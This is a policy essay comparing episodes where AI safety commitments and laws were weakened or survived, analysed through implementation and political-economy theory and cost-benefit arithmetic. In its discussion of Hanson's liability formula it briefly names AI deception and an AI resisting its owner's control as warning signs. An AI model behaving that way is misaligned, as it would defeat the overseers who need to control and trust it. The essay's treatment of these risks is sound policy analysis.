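| Episode | Earlier support | Cost that became specific | Who resisted | What gave way | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises of 2023 and 2024 | Leading developers signed at the White House and Seoul | Pausing while rivals carry on | Several of the same developers | The promise to pause alone | Published safety frameworks |
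| EU code of practice | Meta had signed similar promises at Seoul | Outside testers, fixed deadlines, checks by a regulator | Meta | Nothing in the text | The code, with 21 full signatories |
| Training-data disclosure | EU and California legislators; the UK government in principle | Naming sources that rivals and litigants could use | xAI in court, other developers by omission, UK ministers | Lists of crawled websites; the proposed UK duty | The duty to publish a summary in the EU and California |
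| High-risk rules in the EU and Colorado | Both legislatures had passed them | EU: complying without standards. Colorado: a duty of care and yearly assessments | Companies; Colorado's governor | EU start dates; most of Colorado's law | Most EU requirements; disclosure and record-keeping in Colorado |
| EU compute threshold | France and Germany had voted for the Act | Safety duties for local developers | France and Germany | Nothing so far | The 10^25 threshold |
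| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature had passed it | A release ban, reports of near misses, fines of up to $30 million | Industry groups, investors, the governor | The ban, most near-miss reports, most of the fines | The 72-hour deadline |
| Federal testing order | Five developers already allowed federal tests | Up to 90 days of access before release | David Sacks and unnamed companies | 90 days became 30 | The voluntary scheme |
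| White House accord | Six companies signed it | Auditors and minimum standards, with dates | Nobody openly | Nothing so far | All of it, untested |

In six of the eight cases, somebody refused, delayed or weakened something they had earlier supported, although in the training-data dispute that describes UK ministers better than xAI. The threshold dispute and the accord aren't breakdowns, because this hasn't happened in either of them yet. The breakdowns range from cutting 60 days from a voluntary testing window to repealing most of Colorado's law, so one explanation probably won't cover them all.

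### Too many approvals

The Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, once planned to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. It would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, then lease the terminal to a company that would expand and hire minority workers. Congress had provided the money, local officials seemed to like the idea, and there was little conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened.

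Pressman and Wildavsky (1973), in *Implementation*, blamed the number of people who had to agree. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, quotes their conclusion that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Officials had to get many approvals and then maintain each agreement.

If a programme needs ten separate approvals and each has an 80% chance of being granted, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Even at 95% each, it is only about 60%. A programme can therefore fail even when each participant is likely to approve it.

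The calculation holds only if refusals are final and the approvals don't affect each other, and usually neither is true. If officials can go back once to each participant who refuses, with the same 80% chance of approval, each approval becomes 96% likely and the chance of getting all ten rises to about 66%. Officials can also combine several approvals into one, and early approvals may persuade participants who are still undecided.

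The EU's high-risk rules fit this explanation best. They depended on two standards bodies, guidelines from the Commission, and 27 governments that each had to name authorities, which then had to approve outside assessors. Many of these steps ran late, which could happen without anyone opposing the law.

Anthropic's promise to pause fits worst, because Anthropic wrote the policy itself and needed nobody else's approval to keep or drop the promise. The testing order fits nearly as badly. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute its cancellation to a few last-minute calls and complain that the White House had no reliable process for settling such disagreements. That is close to the opposite of Oakland, because a few people could stop the order without going through any formal process.

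Requiring many approvals can also protect a law, since repealing it takes approvals too. The number of approvals required in the EU helped make its rules late but also made them harder to repeal than Colorado's.

### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) sets out Wilson's argument from his 1973 and 1974 writings. Wilson developed it further in the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), after sending students to find out how government agencies set standards and settle conflicts in practice.

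Most AI safety laws fit what Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* calls "entrepreneurial politics". A few companies bear the costs of making everyone else slightly safer. A company facing a release ban has good reason to hire lobbyists, but a voter whose risk falls only a tiny amount has little reason even to write a letter.

This makes it surprising that such laws ever pass. The United States, for example, adopted car safety laws in the 1960s despite objections from well-organised businesses. Wilson argued that a dramatic event or a skilled leader can make people see a business practice as a public evil. Politicians then gain a lot by attacking the practice and little by compromising, because a compromise would weaken the moral appeal that attracted their supporters. They may therefore pass a law before anyone has worked out terms the companies can accept.

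Wilson thought that amending a law involves different politics from passing one. Gustavsson saw a difficulty with this, because the classification of a policy depends on the starting point. He used Swedish taxes as an example. Suppose a government is deciding whether to cut the top income tax rate from 65% to 60%. Compared with having no income tax, even the lower rate takes money from a few people for the benefit of many, but compared with the existing rate, it benefits a few people at the expense of many.

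New York's RAISE Act fits Wilson's account best, and Gustavsson's point helps explain why. The final text still burdens a few developers compared with having no law, but it relieves them of the June bill's release ban and large fines, while each New Yorker loses a little protection. Wilson used the term "client politics" for cases where benefits are concentrated and costs are scattered, and he expected the beneficiaries to keep a low profile. Hochul and the sponsors negotiated the rewrite mostly in private, although the bill was popular.

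The EU case fits worst with the explanation that concentrated costs produce the strongest resistance. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which cover thousands of providers, but kept the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, even though the heaviest of those duties fall on very few developers.

One possible reason is that most of the largest model developers are American, while providers of high-risk systems are spread across Europe and can complain to their own governments. This explanation still depends on who pays, but it gives more weight to the payers' political connections than to their number. France and Germany, which had local developers to protect, did ask for relief from the model duties.

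### Vague goals that postpone conflict

Richard Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) classifies policies by ambiguity and conflict. Ambiguity means that the goals or the ways of reaching them are unclear. Conflict arises when more than one organisation thinks a policy affects its interests and the organisations "have incongruous views" (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait*, 2021). The two dimensions give four types of policy. The examples come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*.

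| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | *Administrative*: a central authority with enough information and resources can carry it out. Example: eradicating smallpox | *Political*: the more powerful side decides the outcome. Example: public transport |
| **Vague policy** | *Experimental*: results vary with who takes part. Example: Head Start, a US programme for young children | *Symbolic*: the strength of local coalitions decides. Example: youth employment agencies |

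Coleman, Billings and colleagues (2020), in *Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation*, report Matland's view that vagueness can help people agree while they are formulating and approving a policy. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a comment on health policy, argues less charitably that policymakers often choose ambiguous policies to appeal to conflicting groups at once. Either way, some of the support may disappear when somebody fills in the details.

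The Seoul commitments fit this explanation best. Each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk, so all sixteen could sign without yet having to choose between pausing and keeping up with competitors.

The EU code of practice fits worst, because it became much more precise than the Act and most large developers signed it anyway. In the dispute over high-risk systems, companies mainly complained that the rules were too vague, so for them vagueness was a compliance cost.

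Garashi and colleagues also found that clear rules needn't cause conflict. They interviewed 56 people at drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies about rules for reporting side effects. In Jordan and Oman, most of the evidence pointed to clear rules with little conflict. In Kuwait, many people in the industry found the rules unclear, but most of them still agreed with the policy. People who carry out a policy may not want to criticise it in an interview, so the study could understate conflict. Still, it suggests that agreement on the details is possible when the people affected help to write them, as developers did during the nine months it took to draft the EU code.

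Matland's idea therefore works best when a detail forces people to choose between their own interests and those of others. Naming the websites in a training dataset helps authors and hurts developers, so neither side gains from waiting for a better definition. When a company mainly wants to know what a regulator expects, more detail can increase its support. Coleman and colleagues report another criticism, that the model doesn't predict how the people carrying out a policy will behave, which limits its use for forecasting which companies will object.

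### Laws that create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk*, a study of why some US reforms lasted, Eric Patashnik paid more attention to what happens after a law passes. According to Brown University's summary of the book, lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and create positive feedback. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) argue that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass and rarely whether it will build support afterwards. Feedback can also undermine a policy that creates more opponents than defenders.

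Protests led to the repeal of a 1988 reform of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, older people objected to paying premiums immediately for long-term care they would receive later. This problem is even harder for AI safety rules, because companies pay immediately and the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen.

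Colorado's law fits this account best. It never took effect, so no rejected tenant had used it to appeal, no company had years of compliance work to protect, and few people had anything to lose from its repeal. The EU's duties on general-purpose models had been in force for almost a year when the omnibus became law. By then, developers had written documents and the AI Office had hired specialists. That may have helped protect the duties, although a simpler explanation is that their code of practice was ready.

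New York's 72-hour deadline is the worst fit for Patashnik's argument, because it survived through the bill sponsors' bargaining, before any company had built a reporting team around it. This isn't a strong objection, since his argument is mainly about what happens once a law is operating, and the deadline doesn't apply until January 2027. New York better illustrates another danger he discusses in his interview with the Niskanen Center, which is that opponents can regroup and win when a decision moves to a different venue. The companies that failed to stop the bill in the legislature got much of what they wanted when it reached the governor.

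Defenders can also protect a policy without extending it. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare a "tremendous political success" but note that it didn't lead to the coverage for other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for. Published safety frameworks may follow the same pattern. Companies have kept them and legislators now require them, but this hasn't brought back the promise to pause.

### Four plainer accounts

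Most people involved in these disputes gave simpler reasons, and each is right about at least one case.

| Explanation | Fits best | Fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was badly drafted, or its standards were missing | EU high-risk rules: the standards bodies missed their deadline | Training-data summaries: the form asks for crawled websites, but in August 2026 researchers found no developer that had named them |
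| Companies feared rivals or China | Anthropic's promise to pause: it cited competition when it dropped the promise | Colorado: a landlord screening tenants in Denver has no Chinese competitor |
| Lawmakers bundled in unrelated duties | xAI and the EU code: it signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two | Meta and the EU code: it could have signed the safety chapter alone, but refused |
| Opponents had never agreed | New York: trade groups opposed the bill before it passed, and Hochul hadn't endorsed it | Anthropic: it wrote the promise to pause and later removed it |

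Missing standards don't explain why the EU also weakened the duty on staff knowledge of AI, which fits its wish to deregulate better.

If a company worries only about losing ground to rivals, it should prefer a compulsory rule, which would bind its rivals too, to a voluntary one. Anthropic's behaviour partly fits this explanation, since Amodei proposed a longer wait for the whole industry than the company imposed on itself. Sacks took the opposite view, warning that a voluntary review might turn into a licensing system.

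These positions can both make sense if Amodei and Sacks have different rivals in mind. A US law would slow OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, but wouldn't necessarily slow a developer in China. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day window is a real disadvantage in a race. They also conclude that opponents of the May draft objected less to government coercion than to the government having "any settled role at all". If so, China was one reason among several, and a shorter window would not have satisfied these opponents. The problem with the China argument is that people can use it against a delay of any length unless they also estimate the size of the lead and how much of it the delay would use up.

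Bundling is harder to judge because lawmakers often do it on purpose. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics* points out that policymakers may include disparate elements to satisfy different groups. Counting only the companies that objected to the AI Act's copyright rules would leave out the votes those rules may have won.

The claim that opponents had never agreed fits much of the record. It applies to New York's trade groups, probably to Trump, and to Colorado's governor, who signed the 2024 law with reservations. It explains who resisted, but not why they later succeeded. The companies that opposed New York's bill lost in June 2025 and won most of their points in December. Their views hadn't changed, but the decision now belonged to a governor with a veto. Wilson's distinction between passing a law and amending it explains this later success.

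No single explanation covers every case, but a few combinations fit fairly well. In the EU, missing standards and the many approvals required explain most of the delay to the high-risk rules, and a wish to deregulate explains much of the rest. In New York and Colorado, people who had disliked the laws from the start got another chance to change them. Competition best explains why companies weakened voluntary promises to pause. The explanation for Meta's refusal to sign the code is the least certain, because the company's stated reasons apply about as well to the Act, which it had to obey anyway.

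### What the choice of cases leaves out

The selection problem with the four older laws applies here too, because these episodes are famous for the resistance they met. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments set 40 AI safety duties and later relaxed 10 of them, or 25%. Someone who picked eight duties from news reports about disputes might find that governments had relaxed seven, or 88%. The explanations could still be right, but the sample would overstate how often governments relax duties.

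Some demanding duties survived. The best example is the EU's costly safety rules for general-purpose models. The duties and their enforcement both began on the original dates, despite the request for a two-year delay and Meta's refusal to sign the code. The evidence covers only a few months of enforcement.

New York's 72-hour deadline is weaker evidence. A count of surviving duties would include it as fully intact, even though it lost much of its value as a warning when the final law excluded most near misses.

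Other measures in these disputes became stronger. More developers signed federal testing agreements, the EU banned nudification tools, and California turned the voluntary promise of a safety framework into a legal duty.

An opposite bias arises because legislators sometimes remove a difficult duty before passing a law. The removal never appears as a breakdown, so a law can look durable because legislators had already weakened it. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics* notes that policymakers may leave out elements likely to arouse opposition, even effective ones. New York's sponsors dropped the annual independent audit before the June vote. If they had kept it until December and then lost it, the table would list it as another breakdown.

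Comparing duties within the same law avoids some of these problems, because the same politicians decided on them at about the same time. In the omnibus, the EU postponed duties that lacked standards and kept the model duties, which had a finished code. New York kept a deadline that a few staff could meet and dropped a ban that could have stopped a release. These comparisons suggest that a duty is more likely to last if companies know how to comply and if it can't block a product. An important exception to the second condition is that the EU kept its power to restrict access to models. Two laws are also too few to separate the effects of these features from those of the duties' other differences.

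### Which costs drew the most resistance

Legal exposure came up most often. Meta complained of legal uncertainties, and a detailed list of training data could help people sue a developer. Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care, and New York dropped a ban that depended on what a court considered "unreasonable". In each case the company couldn't be sure it had done enough, because a regulator or judge would decide later. Companies seem to have objected less to fixed tasks, such as sending a report within a set number of days.

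The disputes over the promise to pause and the federal testing window centered on delay. Both measures were voluntary, so a company that accepted the delay could lose ground to one that didn't. Google also worried that the EU code would slow approvals, but signed it. The training-data dispute was mainly about disclosure, which was also part of the argument over the EU code. The risk of losing ground to rivals mattered in all of these disputes, mostly because it made companies more reluctant to accept delay or disclosure.

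Money was probably the main cost in at most two of the cases. The clearer candidate is the EU's omnibus, which the Commission defended partly by estimating how much companies would save. But AI developers named missing guidance as their main obstacle, though the resulting uncertainty also costs money because companies have to pay lawyers to interpret the rules. The other candidate is the EU's compute threshold, since France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms that are much smaller than Google.

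For the largest developers, compliance spending was small compared with the other things at stake. In New York, for example, the release ban was probably a bigger concern than the fines. Companies may still understate the role of money in their stated reasons, because protecting American leadership is easier to defend in public than protecting their own payroll budgets.

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies relative to their size, as the audits required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act showed. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to thousands of providers from December 2027, many of them without a large compliance department, so money may matter more in the next dispute than it did in most of the cases compared here.

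## How far policies acceptable to both optimists and pessimists can go

Some writers think governments can avoid much of the argument over how dangerous AI is by choosing policies that are worth having at any plausible level of risk. Their case is strong for mild versions of a policy but weakens as the cost rises, and it doesn't settle who should pay.

### The argument for robust policies

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, "or at least not harmful", even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their "no regret" policies include transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical staff in government.

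"AI as Normal Technology" argues that some disputes have no policy acceptable to both optimists and pessimists. Wider access to open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Licences for building powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but the paper predicts that they would concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a single line of defence. A compromise is unlikely to work in these cases, because a measure against one danger can make the other worse.

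The joint essay in Asterisk makes similar proposals. It also calls for legal protection for independent safety researchers and says current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The two groups agreed on this despite very different forecasts. The three *AI 2027* authors give median dates from 2030 to 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

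Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Governments would gather information, hire experts and test models. This would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies", and taxpayers would pay for most of it. Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. They accept that their policies would be mostly redundant if progress stalls.

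Another approach is to make the expensive requirements conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes rules of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". Transformer calls this a "worldview-agnostic approach". Suppose the protections cost $1 billion. Someone who sees a 1% chance of the capability appearing expects the rule to cost $10 million, plus the cost of testing for it. Someone who sees a 50% chance expects the rule to cost $500 million, but also thinks the protections may well be needed.

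Such a rule is easy to accept while its expensive requirements seem distant, but harder to keep once they are near, as Anthropic's former promise to pause showed.

### The same policy at different strengths

Both camps in the joint essay want independent audits, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for much more than a review of policy documents. Outsiders would check a company's systems, practices and safety claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information". Someone could reasonably support a light review but oppose audits this demanding.

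The economist Robin Hanson, who worries less than many about near-term catastrophe, makes the gap unusually clear in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. He wants policies with big benefits if the risk is high and low costs if it is low. He suggests that AI owners pay damages according to this formula:

damages = (M + harm) × F^N

N counts how many of eight warning signs, such as deception or an AI resisting its owner's control, contributed to the harm. Legislators would choose M and F. Suppose an AI does $9 million of harm, four warning signs contributed, and M is $1 million. The owner would owe about $51 million if F is 1.5 and $810 million if F is 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe very likely, said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. He and Hanson could therefore agree on the formula and still disagree widely about how much an owner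 should owe. Hanson accepts this and says people could then argue over the values of M and F.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise ask people who want strong restrictions to specify where they would stop. They place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures. They also observe that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and protection for researchers, where the two camps agree.

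### A worked example

A simple calculation shows where agreement ends. The expected gain from a safety measure is:

gain = size of the loss × probability of the loss × share of the risk removed

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a measure removes a tenth of the risk. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.01% expects the measure to save $100 million, while a pessimist who puts it at 5% expects it to save $50 billion.

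Both the optimist and the pessimist should accept the measure if it costs $50 million, because at that cost it is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 0.005%. A stricter version that costs $1 billion and works no better is worthwhile only for someone who puts the risk above 0.1%, so only the pessimist should accept it. A policy is therefore "robust" only at a particular cost and across a particular range of risk estimates.

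So far both people are judging for society. Companies are in a different position. Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes. Suppose one company pays for the whole measure and receives 1% of the benefit:

| Who decides | Risk estimate | Expected gain | Measure costing $50 million | Measure costing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
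| Optimist, for society | 0.01% | $100 million | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pessimist, for society | 5% | $50 billion | Accepts | Accepts |
| Optimistic company | 0.01% | $1 million | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pessimistic company | 5% | $500 million | Accepts | Rejects |

The optimistic company now rejects even the cheap measure, although an optimist deciding on behalf of society would accept it. The pessimistic company rejects the $1 billion measure, although it believes the benefit to everyone is 50 times the cost. Convincing a company that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to make it pay for safety measures.

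### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumed loss. *You Don't Have to Be an AI Doomer to Support AI Safety*, a post whose author puts the risk of human extinction from misaligned AI at one in 30, values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion or more. With a loss of $1 quadrillion, the optimist's expected gain rises from $100 million to $10 billion, so the optimist should accept the $1 billion measure too. Two people who agree on the probability can still disagree because they have different catastrophes in mind.

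The calculation also assumes that the measure works. The economist Charles Jones treats this as uncertain in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He values each American life at about $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. In his main example, the chance of extinction is 1%, spending can at most halve that risk, and spending a whole year of national income would cut it by a quarter. The best level of spending is 15.8% of national income a year for a decade. At a risk of 0.5% it is 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero.

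In about a third of Jones's simulations, the optimal spending on AI risk is zero, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on preparing. Someone who accepts Jones's model and puts the risk at 0.1% would disagree. Having taxpayers pay instead of companies therefore doesn't remove the disagreement about risk.

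Several other things are missing:

- An audit may prevent ordinary harms or give regulators useful information, so an optimist may gain more from it than the table suggests.
- A licence could make other risks worse. If an optimist expects that, no price is low enough.
- A company that pays alone may also lose customers to rivals, while a rule that covers everyone reduces that loss.
- Lawsuits or a damaged reputation can give the company more than 1% of the benefit from avoiding harm.

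Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole method, arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate them from. A reply in Lawfare raises the question of whether regulators should do nothing about a new technology that most researchers in the field consider remarkably dangerous, just because the danger is uncertain. The objection is a good reason not to use the calculation to set a fine or a budget. It is a weaker argument against the narrower point, because people who refuse to give a probability still have to decide whether a 90-day wait is too long.

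*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rates each policy across several futures, which it weights equally instead of assigning them probabilities. Its test for "insurance" counts only futures above a set severity, while its test for "no-regret" measures ignores severity. A release ban looks more like insurance than a no-regret measure, and people who don't expect a disaster may not support it.

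### Which limit mattered in the disputes

Support for a policy can end because people disagree about the risk or about who should pay. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether an opponent would accept the rule if someone else paid, or if rivals had to follow it too, because a person who doubts the danger should still object.

Anthropic's willingness to accept restrictions depended mostly on whether its competitors would bear the same burden. The company still warns about catastrophe, but it cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and Amodei later supported a longer wait if rivals had to wait too. France and Germany similarly asked for a higher compute threshold because they wanted to ease the requirements on local firms. The training-data dispute was mostly about competition and lawsuits, so views about catastrophe hardly mattered.

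David Sacks is the clearest case of disagreement about risk. He would not have paid for the testing scheme himself, and he thought government approvals were unnecessary.

In New York, the two limits are hard to separate. The companies and investors who opposed the release ban would have borne its cost, and many of them may also have thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Companies rarely publish their risk estimates, so outsiders can't run the calculation for them.

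The July 2026 hacking incidents probably changed beliefs about risk more than they changed who pays. Afterwards, six companies promised audits but kept control of most of the cost.

Companies may accept a rule because its burden is light, but a change of government can still end it. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock described the burden as roughly five companies each sending one email every few months, although that leaves out the work of preparing each report. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. The government still abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and some conservatives had objected to its legal basis.

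The question of who pays seems to have limited companies more often than disagreement about risk did. Remedies that only try to narrow that disagreement would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Standards, dates and thresholds

The cases give the most support to finishing the standards before the deadline. In the EU, the duties with a finished code of practice stayed on schedule, while those without standards were delayed. But postponing a rule until its standards are ready also rewards anyone who slows their development.

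*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, whose authors generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, suggests a different condition, under which a rule would take effect only when AI tools could do enough of the work to bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This could particularly help small companies. Someone would still have to decide when the tools were good enough, and companies could dispute that decision. The authors acknowledge that AI can't shorten a compulsory waiting period, so their idea would do little to reduce the costs that caused the most trouble in the testing dispute.

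Fixed dates let companies plan, but legislators can still change them. Congress moved the date for train control, for example, and the conditions it attached to the final extension probably did more than the original date to get the system finished. A fixed date with conditional extensions is therefore better supported by the evidence than a fixed date alone.

Thresholds need updating because technology changes faster than most laws. Winter and Bullock point out that California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model of R1, which was then among the best reasoning models. Changing the $100 million figure would have required a new law.

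A regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it. The European Commission can update the systemic-risk threshold, but in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so. Brundage's *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed revising the code every three months, with a three-month grace period, and reviewing the threshold at the same time. This schedule would make it harder for the Commission to put off a decision, but it would also give companies four chances a year to lobby for a higher threshold.

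### Separate laws and public money

Putting each aim in its own law can remove objections unrelated to safety, but the response to the EU code suggests that this wins little extra support from companies.

Public funding more directly addresses the question of who pays. Five leading developers had already agreed to let a federal office test their models, which suggests companies accept testing more easily when the government does the work. But none of the eight AI cases included a broad subsidy for compliance, so the effect of one is mostly a guess.

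Public money is also best at covering the costs that large developers mind least. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with an early, strict version of the EU's model rules. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, evaluations, documentation and quality management would cost about 1.4 million euros, or 0.07% of an investment of almost 2 billion. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they would cost 1.34% of the investment. The Future Society, a think tank that supported stricter rules, didn't count delay, disclosed secrets or legal exposure.

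If a 90-day delay left the 2 billion euros idle when it could otherwise have earned 10% a year, the delay would cost about 49 million euros, 35 times the estimated compliance bill. The real figure might be lower if the developer used its chips for other work in the meantime, or higher if it lost sales. A government could easily pay for the tests, but compensating every developer for lost time would be much more expensive, and no subsidy can make a disclosed secret private again. Subsidies therefore make most sense for small companies, whose main problem is the fixed cost of paperwork and audits.

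### Stating the cost when asking for support

When pollsters, legislators and campaigners ask people to endorse a rule, they could state the burden it would impose. They could ask "Do you support audits that give outsiders access to unreleased models and can delay a release by up to 30 days?" instead of "Do you support independent audits?" Fewer people might agree, but the answers would be better evidence of what people will accept later.

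Officials already make estimates like this for some rules. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how California estimated the cost of its rules on automated decisions and risk assessments. The state started with the share of businesses under its privacy law that the new rules would also cover. The result depends heavily on that share, so a useful estimate would give a range. It would also list the costs it leaves out.

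The main objection to stating costs early is that it would stop good rules from passing. Companies can describe their expenses in detail, while nobody can point to the accident that a rule will prevent. Early estimates can also be too high, as the study of past rules by Harrington and colleagues suggests. *Automated Compliance* gives the example of President Obama's Clean Power Plan for power stations, where compliance cost much less than expected, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. If opponents supply the first estimate, legislators may reject a rule because of an exaggerated figure.

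Leaving out the cost only postpones the argument, often until the people who will pay are in a stronger position, as happened with New York's release ban and Colorado's duty of care. If supporters had stated the cost earlier, they might have accepted a weaker rule, but they could also have designed a cheaper one or found someone else to share the cost. Supporters can also state the expected benefits, so that the cost isn't the only number in the debate.

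This reply is convincing for duties that later collapse, but less so for expensive ones that survive. Congress required automatic brakes for trains before the railroad agency estimated that the costs would far exceed the benefits. If legislators had seen that estimate before the vote, they might have rejected the mandate, and the railroads might never have installed the brakes. If the brakes were worth the money, this case is evidence against stating costs early.
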